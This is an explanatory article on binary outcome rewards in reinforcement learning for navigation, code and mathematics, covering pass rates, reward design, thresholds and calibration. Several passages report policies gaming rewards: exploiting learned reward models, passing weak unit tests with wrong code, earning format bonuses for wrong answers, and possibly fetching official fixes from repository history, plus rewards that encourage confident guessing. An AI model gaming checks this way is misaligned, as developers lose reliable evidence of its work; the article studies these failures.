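# Binary outcome rewards in navigation, code and mathematics: why reinforcement learning relies on them

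## Learning by making an attempt and checking the result

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a model tries something, receives a numerical score called a reward, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. A binary outcome reward is given once, for the final result, and is 1 for success or 0 for failure. Success might mean that a robot reaches its goal, a program passes its tests, or the answer to a mathematics problem is right. Since late 2024 developers have relied on such rewards to train reasoning models, which are language models that write out long working before they answer. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) lists navigation, code generation and mathematical problem solving as typical cases, and calls reinforcement learning the method of choice for them.

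### With and without a target to copy

Supervised learning, the more familiar way to train a model, needs the right output for every training input. Suppose someone has labelled a photograph "cat", and an image classifier, which computes a probability for each label on its list, gives "cat" a probability of 0.2. The training procedure calculates how each of the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) affects that probability, then adjusts them all slightly to raise it. The model does not have to try anything out, because the correct label is known and the model computes its probability directly.

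Text works the same way if a complete target text exists. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and supervised training raises the probability of each token in the target, given the ones before it. But often nobody has a target. The lay summary of *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* gives two examples, finding a route through a maze and working through a mathematics problem. In both, the useful intermediate steps are not provided as labels, and often the only possible check is whether the finished attempt is right.

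In reinforcement learning, the policy is the model being trained, seen as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible next step. *DéjàQ* (2026) describes each token a language model produces as one step, or "action", and the text so far as the situation in which the model acts. An attempt, or rollout, is one complete output sampled from the policy for one task, including the intermediate steps. The verifier is whatever decides whether the attempt succeeded, and its result determines the reward.

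### A maze, a function and a sum

Three small tasks show how these parts fit together.

The maze comes from an experiment by Tajwar and colleagues. Each task is a grid of 17 by 17 cells, which the model receives as a string of symbols, with one for each of the 289 cells (wall, open path, start or goal) and markers for the ends of the rows. The model has about 3 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Its attempt is a string of moves, such as right, right, down, ending with a symbol that means "done". A verifier for such a task can replay the moves on the grid and return 1 if they lead from start to goal through open cells, and 0 if they do not. A maze may have several valid routes, and any of them earns a 1.

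The reward depends only on whether the attempt reaches the goal. A route with a pointless detour therefore gets the same 1 as the shortest route, and an attempt that stops one cell short of the goal gets the same 0 as one that runs into a wall on its first move.

The other two tasks come from Lambert's textbook on training language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. One is to write a Python function, fib(n), that returns the nth Fibonacci number, where the sequence starts with 0 and 1 and each later number is the sum of the two before it. The attempt is a program, which the verifier runs on three unit tests, small checks with known answers: fib(0) must return 0, fib(1) must return 1 and fib(10) must return 55. If all three pass, the reward is 1.

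Running a program is a better check than comparing it with a reference solution, because a correct function can take many forms. It might use a loop, for example, or call itself. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) made this argument in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. To test the argument, they compared each program Codex wrote with a reference solution using BLEU, a measure of how much wording two texts share. The scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily, so resemblance to the reference was a poor guide to whether a program worked.

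A function that returns n when n is below 2, and 55 for everything else, passes all three tests but is wrong for nearly every other input. More tests help catch such errors. The problems that Chen and colleagues published as HumanEval had 7.7 tests each on average; a stricter version, HumanEval+, adds about 764 per problem, according to *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026). But correctness tests don't measure some qualities of code, and *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) lists efficiency, readability, maintainability and security vulnerabilities among them. Lambert's sample solution passes the tests but is inefficient. It calls itself twice for every n above 1, so fib(10) takes 177 calls and fib(40) takes more than 331 million.

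Lambert's mathematics task is to find the sum of all prime numbers less than 20. The primes are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19, and they add up to 77. The model writes a worked solution that ends with its answer in a box, a convention from mathematical typesetting that lets a short program find the number. The verifier extracts the number and compares it with 77. Although the output also contains reasoning, the reward in this kind of training typically depends on the answer (*Hybrid-LoRA*, 2026).

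An attempt can earn full reward even if its working is wrong. For example, an attempt that leaves out 2 and 7 and counts 9 as a prime would list 3, 5, 9, 11, 13, 17 and 19, which still add up to the correct answer, 77. A guess of 77 with no working would also earn full reward.

### Why the model has to be sampled

Training should raise the policy's pass rate p, the probability that one attempt at a given task succeeds. In principle, one could calculate p exactly by adding up the policy's probability of producing each possible attempt that the verifier accepts.

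The pass rate is trivial to compute for the photograph of the cat, because only one label is right and the classifier computes its probability directly. Tajwar and colleagues ran an image-classification experiment because they could read off the pass rate without sampling. This isn't possible for the maze, because there are too many routes to check. With four directions to choose from, there are 4^28 strings of 28 moves, or about 7 × 10^16, and routes can be shorter or longer than that. For the sum of primes, the successful attempts include every text that ends with 77 in a box, however it is worded. The model can compute the probability of any one of these texts, but nobody can list them all and add up their probabilities.

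The only option left is to draw attempts from the policy, check each one and count the successes. Tajwar and colleagues describe these tasks as sampling-based because the objective can be evaluated only by drawing outputs from the model.

Sampling also prevents the direct gradient calculation used in supervised learning. Once the policy has produced a particular string of moves, the reward for that string is fixed at 0 or 1, so differentiating it doesn't show how to improve the model's parameters. The pass rate does change smoothly with the parameters, because they determine how likely each string is. Reinforcement learning algorithms use the sampled attempts and their rewards to estimate which parameter changes would raise the pass rate.

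Lambert summarises the resulting procedure as a cycle of sampling several answers to several questions, adjusting the model towards the correct answers, and repeating with the same questions. Supervised fine-tuning usually passes over its data once or twice, but this cycle can pass over a small set of problems hundreds or thousands of times because each pass produces new attempts.

Known solutions can still be useful at the start of training. In the maze experiment, the model first spent 1,500 supervised training steps learning to copy a given route for each maze. This taught it the output format and ensured that its pass rate was above zero when reinforcement learning began, which matters because a policy that never succeeds has no successes to reinforce.

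### Pass rate, pass@k and groups

Suppose that the policy solves a given maze one time in ten, so p = 0.1. If it makes several independent attempts, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is higher than that. This chance is called pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With one attempt, pass@1 equals the pass rate, 0.10. With eight attempts, pass@8 is 1 − 0.9^8, or about 0.57. The increase comes from the extra attempts, not from any improvement in the policy's ability to solve mazes.

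Pass rates can differ widely between tasks that look alike. Chen and colleagues show three HumanEval problems on which a single program generated by Codex passed with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The easiest was to add 1 to every number in a list, and the hardest was to undo a simple scrambling of letters in groups of three. By the formula, the chance that at least one attempt at the hardest problem succeeds is about 4% with eight attempts and about 39% with a hundred.

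An average pass rate does not show how much pass rates vary between problems. Codex solved 28.8% of the 164 HumanEval problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100 samples per problem. If every problem had a pass rate of 28.8%, 100 samples would have solved practically all of them, so many problems must have had pass rates far below the average.

In practice p is unknown, and anyone who wants pass@k has to estimate it from a limited number of samples. Putting the observed success rate into the formula gives an answer that is too low on average. Chen and colleagues use a different calculation: draw n samples, at least k of them, count the c that are correct, and work out what fraction of all possible selections of k samples would contain no correct one. Subtracting that fraction from 1 gives the estimate:

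pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 2 samples out of 20 are correct, the estimate of pass@8 is 0.65, where the simple formula would give 0.57. With 20 correct out of 200 the two figures nearly agree, at 0.58 and 0.57. Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples per problem.

A high pass@k is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt succeeded. Chen and colleagues tested a version of Codex that they had trained further on correct standalone functions. It solved 77.5% of the problems when they used the unit tests to choose among 100 samples per problem, but 44.5% when they chose the sample to which the model assigned the highest average probability per token. During training, the verifier is always available to identify the successful attempts.

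Training also draws several attempts at each task, and the attempts at one task in a single training step form a group of size G. In the maze experiment, G ranged from 4 to 128 and each step used 256 mazes. An automatic verifier made it possible for the largest runs to check 32,768 attempts per step and nearly 295 million over 9,000 steps.

For a group of G = 8 attempts, pass@8 is the probability that at least one succeeds. At p = 0.1, about 43% of groups contain no successes, 38% contain exactly one, and 19% contain two or more. The success rate within a single group is therefore only a rough estimate of p, although it equals p on average.

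### Where the name RLVR came from

Training language models this way is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The acronym dates from the Tülu 3 report of November 2024, according to Interconnects, the newsletter of Nathan Lambert, who worked on the report at the Allen Institute for AI. Tülu 3 was a family of language models released openly with their training data and methods. Lambert recalls in his textbook that the team first meant to call the method "RL with Ground Truth rewards". In an interview for Latent Space's *The RLVR Revolution* (2025), he adds that they wanted four letters to match RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on predictions of what people would prefer. They dropped "ground truth" because it was too narrow. The term fits the sum of the primes, where the verifier stores the one correct answer, 77. But many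 different programs can be correct Fibonacci functions, and a checking function can accept any program that behaves as required, even when nobody has written a solution beforehand.

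## Binary, outcome-based and verifiable: three separate properties of a reward

The name RLVR refers to only one property of the reward, its verifiability. The rewards for the maze, the Fibonacci function and the sum of primes are also binary and outcome-based, and writers often conflate the three properties. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025), for instance, describes RLVR as using deterministic rules that yield a binary signal. But many rewards have only one or two of these properties. The distinction matters because the main strengths and weaknesses of this kind of training have different causes.

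### Three definitions

A reward is binary if it can take only two values, which don't have to be 1 and 0. *Tulu 3* (2024), for example, gives 10 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If success earns a and failure earns b, the average reward is b + (a − b)p, where p is the pass rate. So whenever a is larger than b, the policy with the highest pass rate has the highest average reward. The size of a − b changes which policy is best only if training weighs the reward against something else, such as a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

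A reward is outcome-based if it is given once, after the attempt has ended. The alternative is to reward individual steps, such as each move that brings a robot closer to its goal. The definition concerns timing, so an outcome-based reward can still depend on how the attempt went.

A reward is verifiable if a program can determine its value by applying an explicit rule. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives as examples matching a mathematics answer and passing tests, and contrasts these with scores from a separate model trained on human preferences or labels. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, makes a similar division. The company used rules for mathematics problems with a definite result and for programming exercises, and a reward model for requests such as creative writing.

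"Verifiable" is therefore narrower than "has a verifier". A person or a neural network can verify whether an attempt succeeded, but neither applies an explicit rule. A neural network is a program, and developers can make it return the same score every time, but that score is still an estimate learned from examples, and nobody can inspect the criterion behind it.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Zaradoukas, Gabrielli and colleagues (2026) train a language model to stop mentioning selected topics, using a list of forbidden terms. The binary reward is 1 if none of the terms appears in the output and 0 otherwise. A graded alternative is exp(−n/τ), where n is the number of forbidden terms in the output and τ is a constant that sets how fast the reward falls. With τ = 2, one forbidden term leaves a reward of 0.61 and three leave 0.22. The same count determines both rewards, so they are equally verifiable.

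### The possible combinations

With two options for each property there are eight combinations, and none of them is contradictory.

| Values | Timing | Source of the verdict | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Once, at the end | Explicit rule | The boxed answer equals 77 |
| Two | Once, at the end | Person or learned model | A supervisor marks a robot's attempt as a success or a failure |
| Graded | Once, at the end | Explicit rule | The fraction of unit tests that a program passes |
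| Graded | Once, at the end | Person or learned model | A reward model's score for a chatbot's answer |
| Two | At each step | Explicit rule | Whether each request to a software tool has the right format |
| Two | At each step | Person or learned model | A penalty whenever a network predicts that failure is near |
| Graded | At each step | Explicit rule | A robot's change in distance to its target |
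| Graded | At each step | Person or learned model | A network's running estimate of how much of the task is complete |

Some published systems use rewards similar to those in the step-by-step examples. *Agent World Model* (2026) rewards correct formatting at each step when training agents to use software tools. In *Memo* (2025), a navigating agent receives a reward based on distance, loses 0.003 per step and gains 2 for reaching the target.

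*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods for evaluating robots, including some that use learned models to judge an attempt while it is under way. One of these estimates progress on a scale from 0 to 1. Another is a monitor that flags steps that fall within 15 steps of a failure. A developer could use this monitor as a reward by turning each flag into a penalty.

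### Cases that test the definitions

Suppose a model answers the Fibonacci task with a function that just returns n. The function passes the tests for fib(0) and fib(1) and fails the one for fib(10). Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, compare two ways of scoring such a program. If there are K tests, and s_k is 1 when the program passes test k and 0 when it fails, the fraction passed is

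r = (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_K) / K.

The graded reward is r itself, which is 2/3 here. The binary reward is 1 if r = 1 and 0 otherwise, so here it is 0. Both come from the same three test results after the program is complete. The fraction of tests passed is therefore a verifiable outcome reward that is not binary. (Li and colleagues found that it didn't reliably produce better final models.)

Other scoring rules give the same function different amounts of credit. *RefineRL* (2026) counts only the tests passed before the first failure and squares the fraction, which gives 4/9, or 0 if the fib(10) test runs first. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 for running without an error and 0.6 for printing any output, and distributes the last 0.4 according to the fraction of tests passed. The function would earn 0.87 if it printed something. All these rewards are verifiable, but their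 designers still had to decide how much credit to give a partly working program.

A success reward scaled by path efficiency is graded in a different way. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) gives the standard formula, known as success weighted by path length:

score = S × L / max(A, L),

where S is 1 for success and 0 for failure, L is the length of the shortest path and A is the distance actually travelled. A robot that reaches its target by a 12.5-metre route when the shortest is 10 metres scores 0.8. Hong, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *SimpleVLN*, tried a reward of this kind, as well as plain success, for a model that follows written directions through buildings.

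The efficiency reward is outcome-based because it is given once per attempt, and verifiable because a simulator can compute it. It is not binary, because successful attempts earn different amounts. But every failed attempt earns 0, whether the robot stopped just outside the target area or in the wrong room. A graded reward relieves sparsity only if it distinguishes between failures. This one does not, so if every attempt in a group fails, the policy can learn no more from it than from a binary reward.

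A format bonus does distinguish between failures, but by their format, which has little to do with solving the task. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) sums an accuracy reward and a format reward with equal weight. If each is 0 or 1, the total can be 0, 1 or 2. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) uses a smaller bonus, so a correct answer earns 1.1 or 1.0 and a wrong one earns 0.1 or 0, depending on its format.

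The bonus can also be large. For a set of school mathematics problems, *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) lists a reward of 2 for the correct answer and five others, worth 1.7 in total, for features such as the right tags and a non-empty reasoning section. A wrong answer can therefore receive up to 1.7 of the 3.7 available. When every answer in a group is wrong, the model learns only formatting from such a reward. To require a format and keep the reward binary, a developer can give a reward of 1 only when the answer is both correct and in the required format.

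Robots often lack a program that can tell whether they have succeeded. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) trains robots on precise jobs such as inserting an Ethernet connector or installing a screw. At the end of each attempt, or episode, a human supervisor labels it a success or a failure, and the reward is 1 or 0. This is a binary outcome reward, but it is not verifiable in the sense defined above. The label may still be objective, since anyone can see whether a connector is in its socket.

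Other yes-or-no labels from people are much vaguer. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) discusses training data in which people label a chatbot's answer only as good or bad. The label might reflect correctness, helpfulness or coherence, and the data do not record which.

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, use a learned judge. Their robot does part of its practice inside a simulator that generates video of what its actions would probably cause, so there is no physical scene for a person to inspect. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, receives 16 frames of an attempt and a question about whether the robot completed its instruction. The reward is

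R = 1 if P("yes") > α, and R = 0 otherwise,

where P("yes") is the probability that the model assigns to the answer "yes". Guo and colleagues first trained the judge on real attempts labelled as successes or failures. When they asked it directly for a yes or a no, it still accepted too many failed attempts, so they required a probability above α = 0.8. The policy then learns to imitate the accepted attempts. This reward is binary and outcome-based, like the supervisor's label in RL Token, but its errors are those of a neural network. Raising α makes the judge stricter with good and bad attempts alike.

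The reward for π∗0.6, a robot model that folds laundry, assembles boxes and makes espresso, is harder to classify. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, start from one success-or-failure label per episode and convert it into a reward for every step:

- −1 for each step before the last
- 0 for the last step if the episode succeeded
- −C for the last step if it failed, where C is a large constant.

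An episode with T steps before the last one therefore totals −T if it succeeds and −T − C if it fails. If C = 1,000, for example, successes after 300 and 500 steps total −300 and −500, while a failure after 300 steps totals −1,300. The reward is graded and given at every step, even though it is built from a binary label given only once. The penalty of −1 per step requires only a count of steps, not a judgement of how well the robot is doing, and it makes speed part of the objective.

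Training then turns these graded totals back into a binary signal. A second network learns to predict the remaining total from any point in an episode. Amin and colleagues use its predictions to estimate each action's advantage, then mark the action as positive if the estimate exceeds a threshold and negative otherwise. The policy receives this mark as an extra input during training. The human label and the mark on each action are therefore binary, but the reward used to get from one to the other is not.

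Even a reward of 1 or 0 given only at the end can favour speed if the objective discounts later rewards, as it does in RL Token. Discounting multiplies a reward at step t by γ^t, where γ is a number below 1. With γ = 0.99, for example, success after 100 steps is worth 0.37 and success after 200 steps is worth 0.13.

### The threshold behind each yes or no

Someone has to decide what counts as success before a reward can be binary. Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL*, write that decision into their definition of the reward for robot tasks:

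r = 1 if d(φ(s), g) ≤ ε, and r = 0 otherwise.

Here s is the state of the robot and its surroundings, φ(s) describes the features of s that matter for the goal, g is the goal, d measures the distance between φ(s) and g, and ε is the tolerance. Changing φ, d or ε can turn a failed attempt into a successful one, but the reward is still binary.

In navigation, the tolerance is a distance. Hong and colleagues count an attempt as a success if the agent stops within 3 metres of the target, the typical threshold according to the navigation survey. For finding objects, *History-Augmented Vision-Language Models for Frontier-Based Zero-Shot Object Navigation* (2025) requires the agent to stop within 1 metre, so stopping 2 metres away would count as a failure.

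Requiring the agent to stop within range is also a choice. On R2R-CE, a standard set of navigation instructions, the strongest model from Hong and colleagues stopped within range in 76.7% of attempts but came within range at some point in 84.1%.

Success in robot manipulation often depends on time limits and judgements of degree. In tests of π∗0.6, the robot had 200 seconds to fold and stack a T-shirt or shorts, and 600 seconds to assemble a box. Guo and colleagues require a book cover to open beyond a set angle, and they allow a small gap where the ends of a hand-drawn circle meet.

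For code, requiring all the tests to pass sets the threshold at r = 1, but the reward also depends on the choice of tests and the time allowed. The sample code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) returns 0 if the tests take longer than three seconds. Lambert's slow Fibonacci function would fail a test of fib(40) under such a limit, even though its answer would be right.

A mathematics checker needs a rule for when two written answers are the same. Wang and colleagues note that a verifier may fail to recognise 3 hours and 180 minutes as equal, or 0.5π and 90° in geometry. The required format can matter even more. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) scores the same models both strictly and leniently, with the lenient measure crediting the final answer whatever its format. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 31.1 percentage points on the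 strict measure and 10.5 points on the lenient one, so about two-thirds of the strict gain depended on how the model presented its answers.

Some cases don't fit either side of a threshold. When Wang and colleagues used a language model to convert people's written comments into yes-or-no labels, 13.8% of the judgements were "partially". They discarded these because the comments didn't make clear whether "partially" meant 10% or 90%. A training run that has to score every attempt can't discard such cases.

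### Which property explains what

Sparsity, meaning that most attempts earn nothing and so teach little, comes from the reward being binary and outcome-based. When all the attempts in a group fail, they receive the same reward, and there are no intermediate rewards to separate the better attempts from the worse. This is true whether a person or a program judges the outcome. The policy has as little to compare when a supervisor correctly rejects eight robot episodes as when eight programs fail a test suite.

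Rewarding only the final result leaves the model free to solve the task in any way. Hong and colleagues use plain success as their main reward partly because any route that completes the task earns it, even one that differs from the reference path. However, faulty reasoning can also earn the full reward, as in the sum of primes example.

How easily a policy can game a reward depends mainly on what produces the verdict. *What Broke & Why* describes a learned reward model as an approximation with flaws that the policy can find. The developers of DeepSeek-R1 avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit them during large-scale training. They excluded models that score outcomes as well as models that score steps, so they objected to learned scoring itself. A learned judge that answers only yes or no still has this weakness.

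An explicit rule protects only as far as it captures the task. A wrong function can pass the three Fibonacci tests, and a format bonus rewards wrong answers if they are formatted correctly.

Who or what judges an attempt also largely determines how many attempts a developer can check. A program can score an attempt almost instantly and at very little cost. Guo and colleagues collected only 50 real attempts per type of task in each round of training, because people had to reset the scene and monitor the robot. They then generated 500 more in simulation for the learned judge to assess.

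## Why these rewards became the default

The case for binary outcome rewards rests on six claims. Developers have no target path to copy, and they can't differentiate the reward directly because the policy samples its actions. Many different attempts can be correct, and a checker accepts all of them. Checking an attempt takes less effort than solving the task or asking people to judge the result. The reward is the same measure people will later use to judge the model. The check is hard to game. Pretrained models already succeed sometimes, so training has something to reinforce.

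Most of these claims would support a graded reward equally well. Only the match with the final measure favours a reward with two values.

### No target to copy

Reinforcement learning gets round both the missing target and the sampling problem, and Tajwar and colleagues regard it as a workaround for them. They consider the natural objective to be the one supervised learning uses, the logarithm of the probability of success. They write that developers use reinforcement learning instead "not because it offers a better objective". The two problems explain why developers sample attempts, but they don't show that the average reward is the best thing to maximise.

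Developers can also create targets by having a stronger model write solutions, keeping those with correct answers, and using them for supervised training. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), chip company Nvidia's report on one of its open models, describes doing this for 95,164 mathematics problems. DeepSeek's V4-Pro model wrote the solutions, another model compared them with reference answers, and 545,431 solutions passed.

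This approach still needs a check to select the solutions and a model that can already solve the problems. Some evidence also suggests that copying solutions leaves room for improvement. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) compares a model fine-tuned until it converged, after about five passes over its data, with one that had about three passes followed by RLVR. Even with a relatively short run of RLVR, the second model matched or beat the first in every domain tested. Fine-tuning on better solutions might have done as well as RLVR.

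On-policy distillation is a more serious rival. The model produces its own attempts, but a stronger "teacher" model scores each token, and no verifier is needed. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) gives the score as

score = log(teacher's probability for the token) − log(student's probability for it).

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the score is log 2, or about 0.69, and training makes the token more likely. Verma's *What Broke & Why* cites a result from Alibaba's Qwen team, in which this method reached a frontier mathematics score with roughly a tenth of the compute that reinforcement learning needed. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using it to replace an entire stage of mixed reinforcement learning.

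However, DeepSeek first used reinforcement learning to train the specialist models that served as teachers, so distillation spread skills that reinforcement learning had helped produce. A developer without a suitable teacher cannot use distillation.

### Many right attempts, including badly reasoned ones

A checker that replays a route or runs a program can accept a solution that nobody anticipated. It also accepts a right answer reached by bad reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) states this objection in its title. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that whether this counts as an error depends on the developer's goal. If the goal is valid reasoning, a correct answer with flawed steps is a false positive, meaning a wrong attempt that the verifier accepts.

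The usual reply is that a bad method may succeed on one problem but will fail on others, so sound reasoning earns more over a large set. How well this works depends on which problems are in the set. The earlier attempt that left out 2 and 7 and counted 9 as a prime gets the right sum for the primes below 30, or below any other limit of 10 or more, because 2 + 7 = 9. A training set made up of such sums would never expose the mistakes. Asking how many primes there are below 20 would, because the flawed list has seven numbers and the true list has eight.

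Developers sometimes correct for errors in the final reward. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that, in training on software tasks, this reward sometimes credited or penalised an attempt wrongly, so its developers added penalties for malformed reasoning and tool calls and ignored attempts that ran out of time or turns.

### What checking costs

Replaying a maze route is easier than finding one. The difference is less clear in mathematics, where comparing a boxed answer with 77 is easy only because someone has already worked out that the answer is 77.

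The saving over human judgement is much larger. The main reinforcement learning run in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* used 8,192 attempts per step, 16 for each of 512 tasks, which makes 983,040 attempts over 120 steps. At one minute per attempt, a person would need 16,384 hours to judge them all, or about eight years of full-time work. A reward model could also score them automatically, and one did for part of this run, but *DeepSeek-V4* notes that conventional reward models first need extensive human annotation.

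Outcomes may be easy to check, but the problems and test environments often take a lot of work to create. *GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese developer Z.ai, describes more than 10,000 environments built from real software engineering work. Outside annotation companies helped create its mathematics and science problems. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) counts 21 environment configurations and 1.2 million attempts for Nemotron 3 Super, an earlier Nvidia model.

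Running the attempts can take a lot of machine time too. Nvidia allowed up to two hours for each attempt when it trained a specialist for Nemotron 3.5 Super on software, search and command-line tasks. Each step had 1,024 attempts, so it could use up to 2,048 hours of running time, spread over many machines.

A developer pays once to build a problem and can then use it for any number of attempts and for later models. But problems become less useful as the policy improves, so the developer has to keep paying for new ones. For one round of training in competitive programming, Nvidia removed every problem that its model solved in all eight attempts, which left only 3,500. Z.ai concentrated on problems that its previous model rarely or never solved but that stronger models could solve.

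### The measure that counts

People who use a program want it to work. Many benchmarks count only complete successes, so a binary outcome reward trains a model on the same criterion they use. Lambert argues that these rewards are closer to developers' goals than standard fine-tuning on example outputs.

A graded score can rise without raising the number of tasks passed. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) reports an example from MCP-Atlas, a test of how well models use software tools. The test divides each task into several claims, scores each one, and passes the task if the average reaches 0.75. Reinforcement learning raised the result on 500 public tasks from about 48 to 56. Further training kept raising the average claim scores, but the official result stopped improving. For example, a task whose score rises from 0.40 to 0.70 raises the average but still fails.

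A binary reward ignores other qualities people care about, such as efficiency and readability. Developers can give these a small weight in the reward, which is then no longer strictly binary. When Nvidia trained a specialist model for video questions, a correct answer with up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning earned the full reward. The reward then fell in a straight line to 95% at 4,096 tokens and stayed there. Wrong answers earned nothing at any length, so brevity could not make up for an error. *DeepSeek-V4* also describes length penalties, which differ between the model's modes for quick and thorough reasoning.

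Readability is harder to reduce to a rule, and developers usually leave it to a learned judge or to separate training on human preferences.

### Guessing and calibration

A binary reward also encourages guessing. Suppose the policy has an answer that is right with probability p. Giving the answer earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the expected reward is p. Writing "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing has a higher expected reward whenever p is above zero.

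Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that benchmarks with binary scoring favor guessing over admitting ignorance, and the argument applies equally to binary training rewards. The researchers asked a DeepSeek model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, but it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Even a blind guess has about a one in 365 chance of being right, so on average it scores higher than admitting ignorance, which earns nothing.

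One remedy is to give some credit for abstaining. If "I don't know" earns a, guessing has a higher expected reward only when p is greater than a. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate credit can significantly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Nvidia adjusted this credit while training a specialist model to follow instructions and state facts. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that the specialist scored 87.0 on a test of avoiding hallucinations (plausible but false statements). The main model scored 4.8 after supervised training, 46.3 after mixed reinforcement learning and 78.7 after distillation from this and other specialists.

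Another remedy is to let the model answer but make it state its confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards: Training LMs to Reason About Their Uncertainty*, add a calibration score to the binary reward. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Their reward is

R = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of how good a probability forecast is. At a confidence of 0.9, a correct answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one earns −0.81. A wrong answer given with a confidence of 0.1 loses only 0.01.

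For an answer that is right with probability p, the average reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)².

The last term is zero only when q = p, so the model does best when it states its true chance of being right. That leaves p², which is higher for answers that are more likely to be correct, so the model still has a reason to choose its best answer.

Some calibration scores lack this property. With a logarithmic penalty instead of a squared one, a model that had a 50% chance of being right and honestly stated that confidence would average 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. It could earn 0 by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating zero confidence.

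Damani and colleagues tested the reward on a model with 7 billion parameters. They trained one version on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of those paragraphs to create uncertainty. They trained another version on 15,000 mathematics problems. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, with answers grouped into ten bands by confidence.

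| Training and test questions | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 |
| Trained and tested on HotpotQA | Correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 |
| Trained and tested on mathematics | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 |
| Trained and tested on mathematics | Correctness and calibration | 72.7% | 0.10 |
| Trained on HotpotQA, tested on six other sets | Correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 |
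| Trained on HotpotQA, tested on six other sets | Correctness and calibration | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Calibration improved greatly, while accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on the kinds of question used in training. On the six other sets, correctness-only training raised the model's calibration error above its original 0.40. Prompting the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34.

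The new reward doesn't stop the model from guessing. An answer with a 10% chance of being right still earns 0.01 on average if the model reports that chance accurately, but the user now sees that the answer is probably wrong.

### Two claims about checks and models

Checks are widely considered hard to game. Gupta and Joshi cite a paper that calls exact answer matching unhackable and a survey that argues a policy cannot trick a compiler. But a policy may be able to get round the check. In Nvidia's software tasks, a repository's later history could contain the official fix, so the developers deleted that history before each attempt and blocked the commands that could download it again. A later section covers how often checks fail and what happens to training when they do.

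The remaining claim is that pretrained models already succeed at some of the tasks. Lambert describes RLVR as taking behaviour that occasionally works in the original model and making it reliable. He adds that, according to several sources, reinforcement learning for reasoning became viable only with leading models from about 2024 onwards. A later section tests this claim on tasks where success is very rare.

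### From STaR to the reasoning models of 2025

Early versions of the method appeared before 2024. In 2022, the self-taught reasoner (STaR) had a language model write out its reasoning, kept the attempts that reached the right answer, and trained the model on them. According to *DCRL* (2026), CodeRL rewarded programs based on their unit test results that same year, and RLEF used feedback from compiling and running programs in 2024. VinePPO came closer to current practice by giving binary rewards for correct answers to mathematics problems. According to Lambert, these early methods either did not scale as far as later ones or sacrificed general ability for better mathematics or code. Tülu 3 used binary rewards while preserving the model's performance on a wide range of other tests.

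Lambert credits OpenAI's o1, previewed in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, with the first successful deployments of this kind of training, and says the whole industry soon made it a priority. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, one reason was that results could be checked automatically, so reinforcement learning no longer had to rely only on subjective preference labels.

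Lambert's list of 26 notable releases from 2025 includes Qwen 3, which he says followed a recipe similar to R1's, and Olmo 3 Think, a fully open model. Olmo 3 Think's developers later trained its successor for nearly four weeks on 220 graphics processors. Some of the releases did not use reinforcement learning. K2-V2 used only supervised training after pretraining, and OpenThoughts is a dataset of examples distilled from another reasoning model.

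### How far "dominant" is deserved

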